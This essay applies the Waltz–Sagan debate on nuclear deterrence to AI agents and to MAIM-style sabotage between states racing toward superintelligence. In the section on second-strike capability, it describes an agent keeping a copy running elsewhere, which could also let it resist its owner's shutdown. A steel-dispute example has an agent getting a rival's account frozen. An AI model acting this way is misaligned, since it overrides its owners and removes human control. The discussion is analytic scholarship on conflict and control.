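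Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States soon joined. In twelve days they destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants Iran was known to be operating. That September, *Why Israel's security doctrine won't help it achieve strategic stability* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) predicted more preventive strikes and another, possibly longer war unless diplomacy settled the matter. On 28 February 2026 Israel and the United States began a much larger campaign and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. This time their aims included changing the regime, so the second war was less purely preventive.

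Waltz was wrong to think that preventive war would seldom look attractive, at least to Israel, which has bombed nuclear sites in Iraq, Syria and Iran. His warning that a country can start again after such an attack has held up better. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), Iran has not let inspectors back into any of the bombed sites, and they have never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it declared in 2025. Takeyh's *The End of Nuclear Diplomacy* (2026) describes Israeli policymakers who now speak of "mowing the grass", meaning repeated strikes that gain time without ending the problem.

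By November 2026 the Iran war had reached a stalemate. *Trump and Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (Nakhoul and Irish, 2026) reports that President Trump was relying on a naval blockade and had concluded that more bombing would not change the outcome and might provoke Iranian attacks on the Gulf's energy industry. Even without nuclear weapons, Iran could threaten enough damage to restrain a superpower somewhat, which fits Waltz's view that leaders respond to the harm they might suffer, although the threat had not been enough to prevent the war.

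Elected leaders ordered these attacks, which fits neither theory neatly. Sagan had found officers pressing for preventive war and civilians restraining them, but in Israel the roles were at times reversed. Israeli television reported in 2012 that in 2010 Prime Minister Netanyahu had wanted the armed forces put on alert for a strike on Iran, and that the chief of staff and the head of the Mossad intelligence service had objected. Sagan's theory allows for civilians choosing preventive war but gives no reason to expect them to be the ones pressing for it.

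Waltz can say that Netanyahu and Trump weighed the consequences and correctly judged that Iran had no nuclear weapon to answer with. This defends his account of how leaders decide, but it exposes a problem with his advice that nuclear weapons should spread slowly. Every new nuclear state has to pass through a stage at which it is threatening enough to attack but too weak to deter the attack, and slow spread could prolong that stage. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) describes the same dilemma for a state that could build a bomb quickly, since that ability may deter its enemies or give them a reason to strike first.

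Other governments may conclude that Iran's mistake was to stop short of building a bomb. Nobody has bombed North Korea, which tested a weapon in 2006. North Korea is a doubtful model, though, since its artillery could already devastate Seoul, and China is its neighbour and ally. Narang and Vaddi argue in *The North Korean Way of Proliferation* (2025) that the United States can still discourage states from seeking the bomb. Waltz's prediction that an Iranian bomb would bring stability remains untested.

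### Counting wars

Political scientists have tried to look beyond individual cases by comparing many countries. They usually record, for each pair of states in each year, whether the two fought and whether neither, one or both had nuclear weapons, then use regression to account for other influences on war.

*Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus 2009) found that disputes and wars were more likely when only one state of a pair had nuclear weapons. When both had them, the odds of war dropped sharply, but the weapons still allowed lower-level violence. Rauchhaus thought the results confirmed some of the main claims of both optimists and pessimists, and together supported the stability–instability paradox.

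Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, disputed the earlier work, pointing out that it implied pairs of nuclear states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight wars. Using methods they considered more appropriate, they found that these pairs were not significantly less likely to fight wars, and neither more nor less prone to low-level conflict. Pairs with one nuclear state had more low-level conflict but no more wars. They suggested that states widen their interests after acquiring nuclear weapons.

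An effect of 2.7 million is far too large to estimate from so short a history. Pairs of nuclear states had accumulated about 690 pair-years (one pair of states for one year) by the end of 2000, based on the arsenal dates given earlier. Regressions of this kind tend to produce enormous estimates when one group contains no wars, because a larger effect always fits the data slightly better.

Suppose that similar pairs without nuclear weapons would fight one war every 1,000 pair-years. This rate is invented, but it shows the difficulty. If nuclear weapons made no difference, we would expect about 0.7 wars in the period. The table compares that with the number we would expect if the weapons made war ten times rarer.

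| Wars between nuclear states by 2000 | Chance if the weapons have no effect | Chance if they cut the risk tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 93% |
| Exactly one | 35% | 6% |

A record with no wars would favour the tenfold effect by only a little under two to one, while a record with one war would favour no effect by more than five to one. Researchers commonly require 1,000 battle deaths before they call a conflict a war, and Kargil is close to that threshold, so a few hundred disputed Pakistani casualties can change which side the evidence favours. Bell and Miller's result does not prove that nuclear weapons have no effect, because a real effect could easily fail to reach statistical significance with so little data.

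Selection makes the problem worse, because countries with dangerous enemies want nuclear weapons most. Pairs of nuclear states such as India and Pakistan might therefore fight more than other pairs even if the weapons restrained them. On the other hand, pairs such as Britain and France are allies and would be at peace without the weapons.

In *Nuclear weapons as shields* (2009), Beardsley and Asal tried to correct for two such effects using all international crises from 1945 to 2000. They found that the opponents of nuclear states were more restrained about turning to violence, though the weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred. States with nuclear programmes were more prone to crises, which fits what happened to Iran.

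Later studies have not settled the debate. Suh (2023), in *Does the bomb really embolden*, reanalysed Bell and Miller's data using other ways of handling differences between pairs of states. The finding that nuclear weapons embolden their owners proved fragile, but a deterrent effect held up. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, argued that earlier results were mixed because scholars had overlooked indirect conflict. When they included it, pairs of nuclear states were significantly more likely to fight each other indirectly. If they are right, some of the apparent peace between nuclear states reflects a shift from direct to indirect conflict.

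### The nuclear taboo

Waltz credited fear of retaliation for the absence of nuclear war, but that can't explain why nuclear states have not used their weapons against enemies without nuclear weapons. The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, or against Iraq in 1991. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that a moral prohibition had developed since 1945, and that leaders came to see nuclear use as something a civilized country does not do. On this view, some of the restraint that Waltz attributed to deterrence would have existed anyway.

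Attackers sometimes seem to have counted on nuclear states not to use their weapons. Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli-held territory in 1973, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, although Israel and Britain had nuclear weapons and their attackers did not. Waltz could reply that all three attackers had limited aims in disputed territory, and that he had never claimed deterrence was reliable in such cases.

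The taboo may be weaker than Tannenwald hoped. In a 2017 survey experiment, Sagan and Benjamin Valentino found that a clear majority of Americans would approve of a nuclear strike that killed two million Iranian civilians if it saved 20,000 American soldiers. Leaders in office may be more reluctant than people answering a survey. But Musharraf later admitted, according to the Daily Times, that he considered using nuclear weapons against India in 2002 and held back only because he feared Indian retaliation. If he was telling the truth, deterrence restrained him far more than the taboo did.

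### What each side has had to give up

By 2012 Waltz no longer held out much hope that nuclear weapons would stop rivals from fighting altogether. In *Iran and the Bomb* (Kahl and Waltz 2012), the American scholar Colin Kahl argued that a nuclear Iran would bring more terrorism and a risk of nuclear war, and Waltz accepted that deterrence would come with more low-level conflict. This is a considerable retreat from his claim that new nuclear states would be as careful as the old ones, but it is consistent with his central prediction that nuclear states would avoid full-scale war with each other. No nuclear state has launched such a war on another, and India and Pakistan, which fought large wars in 1965 and 1971, have not fought one since their nuclear tests.

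Pessimists have had to accept the record since the 1990s. In *The Fragile Balance of Terror*, Narang and Sagan granted that nuclear states have become more cautious. The 1999 Kargil conflict is good evidence for the pessimists' worry about poor relations between civilians and soldiers, but much weaker evidence that such relations lead to nuclear war, because the fighting stayed small.

The record gives more support to Sagan's doubt that the small, unassembled arsenals of South Asia would last. India and Pakistan now have roughly 170 to 180 warheads each. India has sent a submarine on patrol with nuclear missiles, and a submarine can't easily store warheads apart from its missiles. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute suggested in 2024 that India may be starting to keep some warheads mounted on their missiles in peacetime. The arrangements that Karl cited against the pessimists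 in 2001 are gradually disappearing, and the fighting in 2025 was heavier than in any crisis since Kargil.

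## What in an AI system corresponds to the state and to the organization?

India and Pakistan each have a government that makes decisions and armed forces that carry them out, so Waltz's argument clearly applies to the government and Sagan's to the armed forces. An AI agent has no such obvious division. It runs on a company's computers, works for a user, may share its task with other agents, and has habits from its training that may be unintended. Before applying either argument, one has to decide what counts as the decision maker and what counts as the organization beneath it.

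### Three levels

| Treated as a unitary actor | The organization inside it |
|---|---|
| A state that uses AI | Its ministries, armed forces and contractors, with their AI systems |
| A company that runs AI agents | Its managers, engineers and rules, and the teams of agents that divide its work |
| A single AI agent | The habits its model learned in training, and the software that connects it to its tools |

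The state's role changes little from the nuclear case. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states deter one another from destabilizing AI projects, so AI takes the place of the weapon. Sagan's theory also fits a company fairly well, because a company is an organization of people with budgets, routines and rivalries, whatever it makes.

The comparison fits a single agent less closely. A trained model has something like an organization's routines. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, suspects that one model held back in simulated nuclear crises, even when this made it lose, because human raters had rewarded peaceable answers during its training. But a single model has no departments competing for money. Sagan's argument about divided interests applies only when several agents with different goals, or people, are involved.

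Even a single model may not be a unitary actor. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight leading models each question about nuclear policy five times, shuffling the answer options each time. On questions about escalation, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43% of cases. Part of this variation probably comes from a randomness setting that a developer could turn down. Still, a rival trying to deter such a model would face a range of likely responses instead of one settled policy.

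Few authors apply Waltz or Sagan to AI by name. Payne draws on Waltz's general theory of international politics, not his argument about the spread of nuclear weapons. Under that theory, states with similar capabilities should behave similarly, but Payne found that which model was playing mattered more. *Machine Failing* (2024) starts from Sagan's work on nuclear accidents but departs from it by arguing that procurement officials and contractors created the conditions for many military software accidents long before anyone used the software. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, and AIhub's *Robust human organizations* (2019) use the accident theories that Sagan compared, but don't take up his dispute with Waltz. Nobody seems to have applied the whole debate to AI agents, so the pairings in the table are inferences from the two theories.

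*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, by Goldstein, comes closest to Waltz. Goldstein says the AI side in a war might be, for example, one very capable agent, a swarm of identical agents, or a corporation or government of different ones. He argues that the form matters less than the strategic situation, and he leaves out rivalries within each side. He calls the result a worst-case scenario because war could break out even if both sides played their best strategies. Sagan would probably consider it closer to the best case, since it omits all wars caused by a failure in one side's organization.

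### A dispute over a contract

Suppose two manufacturers buy steel under a joint contract, and each leaves its purchasing to an AI agent. The supplier refunds $100,000 for a late delivery. The contract has no rule for dividing the refund, and each agent claims all of it. The agents can agree on a split or go to arbitration, which costs each company $20,000 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum.

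If the companies are the unitary actors, they should settle. Arbitration is worth $30,000 to each on average, which is $50,000 (half of $100,000) minus the $20,000 fee. Both therefore gain from any split that gives each more than $30,000.

If the agents are the unitary actors, the prediction depends on what their instructions and training lead them to pursue. Suppose each company scores its agent on the money it recovers and pays the $20,000 arbitration fee out of the legal department's budget. At even odds, arbitration is then worth $50,000 to each agent, so only an even split of the $100,000 will satisfy both. If each agent optimistically puts its chance of winning at 60%, each will hold out for $60,000 and they will fail to agree. Two equally optimistic companies would still settle, because each would value arbitration at only $40,000 after paying the fee.

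Organization theory suggests that the dispute might reach arbitration without anyone comparing these sums. One company may have a rule, written for larger disputes, that it files every claim still open after 30 days. If one agent negotiates while another tracks deadlines, the second may file the claim when the first is about to reach a deal. Or a single agent may have learned in training to be agreeable and give the money away at once, which would avoid arbitration, but no one could have predicted it from the company's interests.

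The level also affects the remedy. Charging the arbitration fee against the agent's score would correct its incentives but do nothing about the 30-day rule.

### Why rational parties fight

The sums in the steel dispute come from *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995), with dollars changed to thousands of dollars. James Fearon, an American political scientist, imagined two people or states dividing $100. Each could pay $20 to fight for an even chance of the whole amount, so both would do better with any split that gave each side at least $31. Fearon noted that economists had analysed the choice between settling a lawsuit and going to trial in the same way.

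More generally, suppose side A has a chance p of winning, and fighting would cost the two sides c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub>, measured as shares of the prize. If neither side likes gambling and the prize can be divided, both prefer any settlement that gives A a share between

p − c<sub>A</sub> and p + c<sub>B</sub>

In the example, this range runs from 0.3 to 0.7. Such a range always exists because fighting always involves some loss. Fearon wanted to know why states sometimes fail to settle within it.

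Waltz's general theory did not answer that question. In his 1959 book, he wrote that war occurs because nothing prevents it. Fearon replied that the absence of a world government explains why states are free to fight, but not why they would fight when a bargain would do them less harm. He found three logically sound explanations, and much of the theory of conflict between AI systems starts from them.

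Private information is one reason two sides may fail to reach a deal. If each side is certain of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no division of $100 will satisfy both. Two rational parties with the same evidence should make the same estimate, so at least one of them must know something the other doesn't. Neither can take the other's word about its strength, because each has a reason to exaggerate to get a better deal. Before Japan and Russia went to war in 1904, for example, many Russians thought little of the Japanese army, perhaps partly because Japan had kept its strength secret. Goldstein expects the problem to be worse between humans and AI systems, because nobody knows how to turn a test score into a chance of victory, and there have been no earlier wars between them to learn from.

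The parties may also have a commitment problem, in which a settlement would suit both but one of them would later have a reason to break it. Suppose $100 is at stake in each of three years, whoever wins a fight now keeps all $300, and fighting costs each side $20. The sides are evenly matched this year, so fighting is worth $130 to each, while sharing equally for three years would give each $150. But one side's chance of winning will fall to 10% next year. A fight over the remaining $200 would then be worth nothing to it after costs, so its rival could keep everything. The rival can offer at most this year's $100 now, which is less than $130, so the declining side attacks. This is Fearon's explanation of preventive war. The rival's growing strength isn't enough to cause war by itself, because the two sides could still settle if the rival could bind itself to keep sharing. *Will competition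 over advanced AI lead to war?* applies the same reasoning to states competing over AI and treats commitment problems as the greater danger.

Fearon's remaining explanation is that the parties may be unable to divide what they are fighting over, such as a throne. He found this less convincing, because one side can usually compensate the other with money, or they can take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Clifton adapts an example from the political scientist Robert Powell, in which two countries agree to run a war simulation that both trust and give the disputed territory to the simulated winner. But a loser that thinks it could win a real war may not accept the result, which brings back the commitment problem.

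### Would more capable agents avoid these fights?

In a 2020 research agenda, Clifton asked how Fearon's account would change for AI systems that can make binding commitments, modify themselves or build successors, and predict one another's behaviour. The agenda covered both powerful agents with broad goals and people who each rely on narrow AI tools, so it did not settle on one level of comparison.

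Clifton worried that the ability to make commitments could be dangerous. In the game of Chicken, a driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, so each driver has a reason to throw theirs away first. AI systems, or the people overseeing them, might similarly rush to commit to carrying out threats.

His caution about assuming rationality covered systems that include human decision makers as well as trained agents, so it applies to Sagan's military organizations about as well as to an AI system. If he is right, calculations like Fearon's may describe what would be good for a system without predicting what it will do.

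Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni put this doubt aside in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (2022). They assumed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities, would choose whatever it expected to serve its goals best. In the second part of their analysis, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, they asked why such agents would ever have a fight that left all of them worse off.

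They saw some reasons for optimism. An AGI could copy itself and let a rival inspect the copy, which would help with private information. Two AGIs could also jointly build a successor whose goal was to carry out their treaty, which would help with commitment. But they gave three reasons why these solutions might fail:

- An agent that stops to make itself easier to inspect may fall behind its rivals, especially early on, when several systems are growing stronger quickly.
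- Agents may become able to start a destructive conflict before they become able to inspect one another or design successors.
- A very complex agent's willingness to fight may be too hard to summarize or verify, even if it wants to reveal it.

Some conflicts could also occur without any secrets or broken promises. In Fearon's $100 example, suppose each agent can bind itself in advance to accept nothing less than $60. If only one does so, it gets $60 and the other settles for $40. If neither does, they get $50 each. If both do, they fight, and each ends up with $30 on average. An agent therefore gains by committing itself if it thinks the other is less than 50% likely to have done the same. If both agents think this, they will fight even though both are rational and can keep their word.

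Finally, an agent may find conflict more attractive because it likes taking risks or values harm to its rival. Clifton and his co-authors thought training could produce such spite if developers select agents for doing better than their opponents, since harming an opponent then improves an agent's ranking. They also warned that small improvements in the ability to commit might make matters worse by encouraging more threats.

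For Waltz's conclusion to hold, the two sides must therefore be rational and war must be ruinous. Two sides that are both certain of winning can't agree on how to divide $100 if a fight costs each of them $20, because each expects to gain $80 by fighting. If a fight costs each more than $50, they can agree, because each expects to gain less than $50 by fighting and would do better with half. Waltz thought nuclear war would do so much more damage than any prize was worth that a settlement would exist however badly the two sides misjudged their chances. Nothing in the steel dispute is comparable to losing a city. Even the prospect of enormous losses doesn't remove every danger, since attacking a rival that is still arming may do the attacker little harm, and two governments may each commit themselves because they believe the other will back down.

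### What does an agent have to lose?

Sagan's three requirements for stable deterrence can be restated for AI agents, although this too is an inference. The first is that no state attacks a rival that is still arming. An AI agent might violate this requirement by trying to have a rival agent's access revoked before the rival's owner upgrades to a stronger model. Goldstein argues that power shifts between humans and AI systems may be large and sudden. Such shifts are especially dangerous because the weaker party has little time to negotiate as the stronger one gains ground.

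The fear of losing something might restrain the attacker. In the worked example of Waltz's argument, a 1% chance of retaliation was enough to deter an attacker that stood to lose 100 times what it could gain. If the attacker stands to lose no more than it could gain, the chance has to be at least 50% to deter it. If it has nothing to lose, even certain retaliation can't make it worse off for attacking. An agent that owns nothing and stops running when its task is finished may have almost nothing to lose.

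Goldstein points out that AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory. This makes a war harder to limit as well as to prevent, since human enemies have often treated coastlines, borders and the difference between soldiers and civilians as recognisable limits. One of his suggestions is to give AI systems physical territory. That seems unlikely to help with a purchasing agent, but the company behind it has money, customers and a reputation to lose. Threats can work on the company if it can make the agent cautious too.

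### Can it retaliate after being disabled?

Second-strike capability raises a more awkward problem, because an agent that can retaliate after a rival has disabled it may also be able to resist its owner's attempts to turn it off. If a rival gets a purchasing agent's account suspended, the agent can retaliate only if it has a copy running elsewhere or has left instructions with another program. Either would make its threat to retaliate more credible. A government wants its missiles to survive an enemy attack and can usually still decide not to fire them, but an agent acting on its own goals would both decide whether to retaliate and carry out the retaliation.

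Goldstein expects off-switches to be hard for humans and AI systems to bargain over, because an AI system that accepts one becomes weaker and so less able to enforce whatever humans promised in return.

In ordinary business, if a rival disables a company's agent, the company can retaliate by suing, complaining to the platform or stopping trade. The agent's own survival is therefore much less important. But this kind of retaliation depends on courts and contracts, whereas Waltz's argument began with states that have no higher authority to protect them. The more AI agents resemble those states in having nobody to enforce agreements, the more they would need their own means of retaliation, and the harder they would be to control.

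### Who can authorise harm?

Sagan's remaining requirement was that arsenals not be prone to accidental or unauthorized use. In a nuclear state, it is usually clear who has the authority to order a launch. With an AI agent, the user sets the task, the company running the agent gives it access to accounts and tools, and the developer trains the model to refuse certain requests. Each may assume that another has ruled out a harmful action.

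The same act may also count as a decision at one level and an accident at another. Suppose one of the steel companies' agents deliberately gets the other's account frozen to win the refund. If we treat the agent as the unitary actor, this is an attack, and a stronger threat might have prevented it. If we treat the company as the unitary actor, it is closer to what the officers at Malmstrom did with their missiles. A threat against the company could give it a reason to supervise the agent better, but would not by itself change what the agent did.

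Nuclear safeguards are only a partial guide here. An essay on superintelligence from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, observes that nuclear security consists of controlling people through locks, chains of command and treaties. AI safety also means controlling a system that might outwit its makers, whereas a warhead can't try to get around its lock. A purchasing agent is of little use without access to accounts and payments, so its owner often grants that access in advance, as some governments have given commanders advance authority to fire. A company could require a person to approve every serious step, but it bought the agent to speed up the work, and the approvals would slow it down.

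Even a clear order may fail to reach everyone. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that in deterrence between states over AI, as in nuclear security, there is always someone who "doesn't get the word". The same could happen in a team of agents. The two steel companies might agree to settle, but the agent that watches the deadlines might file the claim anyway because it was never told.

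## Would threats between states restrain dangerous AI projects?

The states competing over AI have cities, armies and power grids to lose, while a purchasing agent may have almost nothing. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) made the best-known proposal for deterrence between these states. They expected that if one country came close to building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They wanted states to turn this threat of sabotage into a system of deterrence, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

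### How MAIM would work

States fear a rival's superintelligence because it might defeat nuclear deterrence. A country that had it could develop weapons faster than anyone else, and might learn to find an enemy's submarines or shoot down all its missiles. That country also could not reassure its rivals, because nothing would bind it to keep its promises later. Fearon identified this commitment problem as a cause of preventive war. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) give the example of Russia, which would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully.

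Under MAIM, a state that detected such a project would respond in steps, which strategists call an escalation ladder. It would begin with espionage and covert sabotage, such as corrupting the data or software used to train a model. If that failed, it could move to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the rival a chance to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems design their own successors without human researchers. They think the threat is credible because AI projects have fragile supply chains, lax security and data centres that are too large and hot to put underground easily.

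To make the system safer, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to clarify the escalation ladder in advance, inspect one another's data centres and build them in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people. They also want dangerous AI capabilities "restricted to rational actors". This restriction would help keep them from terrorists who don't fear retaliation, but it does little to answer Sagan, because the officers he described were mostly rational people pursuing the interests of their own services.

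### MAIM and Sagan's requirements

One of Sagan's requirements for stable deterrence was that no state attack a rival that is still arming, and MAIM is a threat to do that. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that nuclear deterrence is different because states threaten to retaliate only after an attack. They compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme and regard it as self-defence, since they think a bid for total dominance could count as an act of war. They made the comparison in September 2025, and it looks worse now because a larger war with Iran has followed. Iran also had no nuclear weapons, whereas the United States and China both have them.

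Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and they think an attack would be especially likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. They suspect that, for now, officials will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes preventive war less likely. Waltz expected nuclear weapons to keep the peace because any government could foresee what they would do, whereas a government that foresees what a rival's superintelligence would do has more reason to attack.

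Sagan also required forces that could survive a first strike. MAIM depends on AI projects remaining vulnerable, and Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to protect them so heavily that rivals become alarmed. This vulnerability can tempt both sides to attack first. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes a spiral in which each country expects to be attacked as soon as it seems close to success, and so attacks before the other can. The temptation is weaker than it would be with vulnerable missiles, because a country that loses its data centres still has its missiles and hackers and can sabotage the attacker's project in return.

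MAIM does worst on Sagan's remaining requirement, that weapons not be prone to accidental or unauthorized use. A state has to decide whether a distant project is dangerous, and Arnold doubts it could do so reliably. American officials might see China stockpiling advanced chips for an ordinary cloud computing service and mistake this for a rush to superintelligence. They might also miss a real advance that came from better algorithms. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised them with a model that needed much less computing power than rival American models.

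False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that an intelligence service watches 100 large AI projects, one of which is dangerous. It recognises a dangerous project 90% of the time and wrongly flags a harmless one 5% of the time. On average it will flag about five harmless projects and 0.9 dangerous ones, so about 85% of its alarms will be false. If inspections cut the error rate for harmless projects to 0.1%, only about 10% of its alarms will be false.

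Someone might also commit sabotage without any leader's approval. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states will be ready to act because a military cyber command "does not need much excuse" to prepare attacks on AI data centres. They offer this as evidence that the threat is credible, but Sagan would probably have read it as a warning. Officers who routinely prepare such attacks may also plant malicious software early to secure access later. If the other country finds the software, its government can't easily tell whether an attack is being prepared or is already under way.

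Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't depend on knowing who carried out an attack, because a project's owners can fear sabotage without knowing where it will come from. That may be true of deterrence, but a government that has just lost a data centre still has to decide whom to blame.

### Can inspections and clear warnings solve this?

Inspection is the most promising answer to false alarms, but states would have to agree to it first. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states a reason to agree. In *Refining MAIM*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, David Abecassis argues that this reasoning is circular. A state would need to threaten sabotage to get inspectors in, but without inspectors it couldn't tell when the rival had done the thing it was threatening to punish.

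Abecassis also expects rivals to approach the forbidden activity in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. AI systems take over AI research gradually, so there may be no particular day on which a recursion begins. Rendall and colleagues note that coding agents already have a crucial role in building new models.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats can work without a precise limit. American generals have indicated that the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its infrastructure. They have not said how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Governments could start with a rough understanding and refine it through talks, and if talks failed, mild sabotage would serve as a warning. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence,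 which would leave time to respond.

This is reasonable as long as the rival recognises the warning. But an engineer who finds a ruined training run may blame a software fault, and a government that does suspect sabotage may treat it as the start of a war. The power grid is also a poor comparison, because a blackout is obvious to everyone.

### Would rational states do better?

Unauthorized sabotage and careless intelligence work are failures of the organizations under a government, so they are objections to treating the state as a single, rational actor. Abecassis adds that domestic politics or a leader's psychology might lead a government to take wild risks. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the threat of sabotage can restrain only governments that already believe sabotage is a danger. Wiser and better-organized governments would reduce all these problems.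 Other objections apply even to perfectly rational states. For example, incomplete evidence can still mislead a rational government into a false alarm.

One of these objections is that a state loses too little from sabotage to be deterred by it. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well try. In the worked example of Waltz's argument, the attacker stood to lose far more than it could gain, but here the possible gain may be much larger than the loss. If a government values dominance at 100 times the cost of its AI project, and the project is all it can lose, sabotage must have a more than 99% chance of success to deter it.

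Abecassis doubts that sabotage could be nearly that reliable. Developers can restart training from a saved copy, and even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In tabletop exercises he has seen, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed development but never stopped it. A state could make the threat more frightening by adding targets unrelated to AI, but this would also make war more likely.

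Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat would be useful even against a determined rival, because it would push the rival towards less dangerous research methods and force it to spend money on protection. If the rival refused all inspection and pressed on, other states would at least know its intentions. But they concede that rational states will inevitably escalate unless they also cooperate.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar conclusion by assuming that states are rational, well informed and chiefly concerned with survival. They argue that a country racing towards superintelligence can avoid a serious risk of war only if at least one of three things is true:

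- Its rivals do not understand what superintelligence would mean. In that case they are not racing, and the country has no need to race either.
- Its rivals do not know how far it has got. This is unlikely, because they can watch its energy use, supply chains and researchers.
- Its rivals think they can win. The race is then so close that neither side can spare time for safety.

Otherwise, Katzke and Futerman expect a rival to consider a limited strike on data centres or chip factories, betting that the victim would not start a nuclear war over the loss. The stability–instability paradox describes the same bet in South Asia.

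All these arguments assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage. *Against racing to AGI* disputes this, arguing in part that rivals could steal a leading model and catch up. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligent attacker. Waltz would surely have agreed, since he thought an attacker had to be certain of destroying almost every warhead. If nuclear deterrence would survive superintelligence, states have much less reason to sabotage one another's AI projects.

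### Why a shared disaster may not deter

Superintelligence might also escape its makers' control and harm every country. The danger of nuclear war restrained everybody, but David Tan, a finance researcher, argues that this danger might not. The May 2026 draft of his *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* presents a formal model of two states racing to build artificial general intelligence. The states may fall into what Tan calls a "suicide region", where each goes ahead although it expects to lose by doing so.

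Let V be the value of the prize, I the cost of going first, D the damage a state suffers if things go wrong, and π the chance that they go right. Going first is worth, on average,

π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

In a nuclear standoff, things go right for the attacker if it destroys the enemy's arsenal before the enemy can retaliate. A state that waits keeps the peace, which counts as zero. Striking first is therefore worthwhile only if V is greater than

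(I + (1 − π) × D)/π

The more destructive the war would be, the larger the prize would have to be.

In the AI race, things go right if the winner keeps control of its AI. A state that waits while its rival goes ahead wins nothing, but it suffers the damage, D, if the rival loses control. Waiting is therefore worth −(1 − π) × D. The value of going first includes the same term, so it cancels out when the state compares the two. Going first is better whenever V is greater than I/π, however large D is.

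The table gives the prize needed to justify going first if I is 1 and π is 50%.

| Damage if things go wrong (D) | Nuclear first strike | AI race |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 2 |
| 100 | 102 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 1,002 | 2 |

If D is 100 and the prize is worth 20, a state that goes first in the AI race expects to lose 41. It goes ahead anyway, because it expects to lose 50 if its rival goes first.

The result depends heavily on what the state expects its rival to do. In the nuclear case, Tan assumes that if one state waits, the other will too, but in the AI race he assumes that the rival will go ahead. If both states could count on each other to wait, waiting would be worth zero in the AI race too, and the prize would again have to exceed 102. Tan intends his model for a race that is already under way, so it does not show that states must start one. The model also leaves out sabotage. A reliable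 threat of sabotage might help by making each state more confident that the other will wait.

Inspection has mixed effects in Tan's analysis. The leader can slow down if inspection shows that its rival is years from success, but the state that is behind may rush out an unsafe system if it learns that the leader is about to succeed. Tan would therefore combine inspection with a treaty to share the prize. In the example with D at 100, the loser would have to receive about 49.5% of the prize for each state to wait as long as their joint interest requires. But a winner with overwhelming power could break the treaty, which is the same commitment problem that made rivals want to sabotage the leader.

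### Trust and resilience

Katzke and Futerman think states can stay out of the race if each can verify that the other is staying out. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a similar game, a stag hunt. Each state gets 5 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival has more than a one in three chance of doing the same. They warn against putting much weight on the exact numbers, but the order of the payoffs matters. If racing alone were worth more than mutual restraint, a state would have reason to race even against a rival it trusted.

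In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) also finds that shared risks such as misuse and loss of control could create conditions for cooperation. This conflicts less with Tan's result than it seems to, because a shared danger gives states a reason to agree on restraint but little reason to hold back alone.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are undecided about MAIM. It might gain time for safety research and negotiation, but they doubt it could last. As algorithms and chips improve, developers will need fewer large data centres, leaving saboteurs fewer obvious targets.

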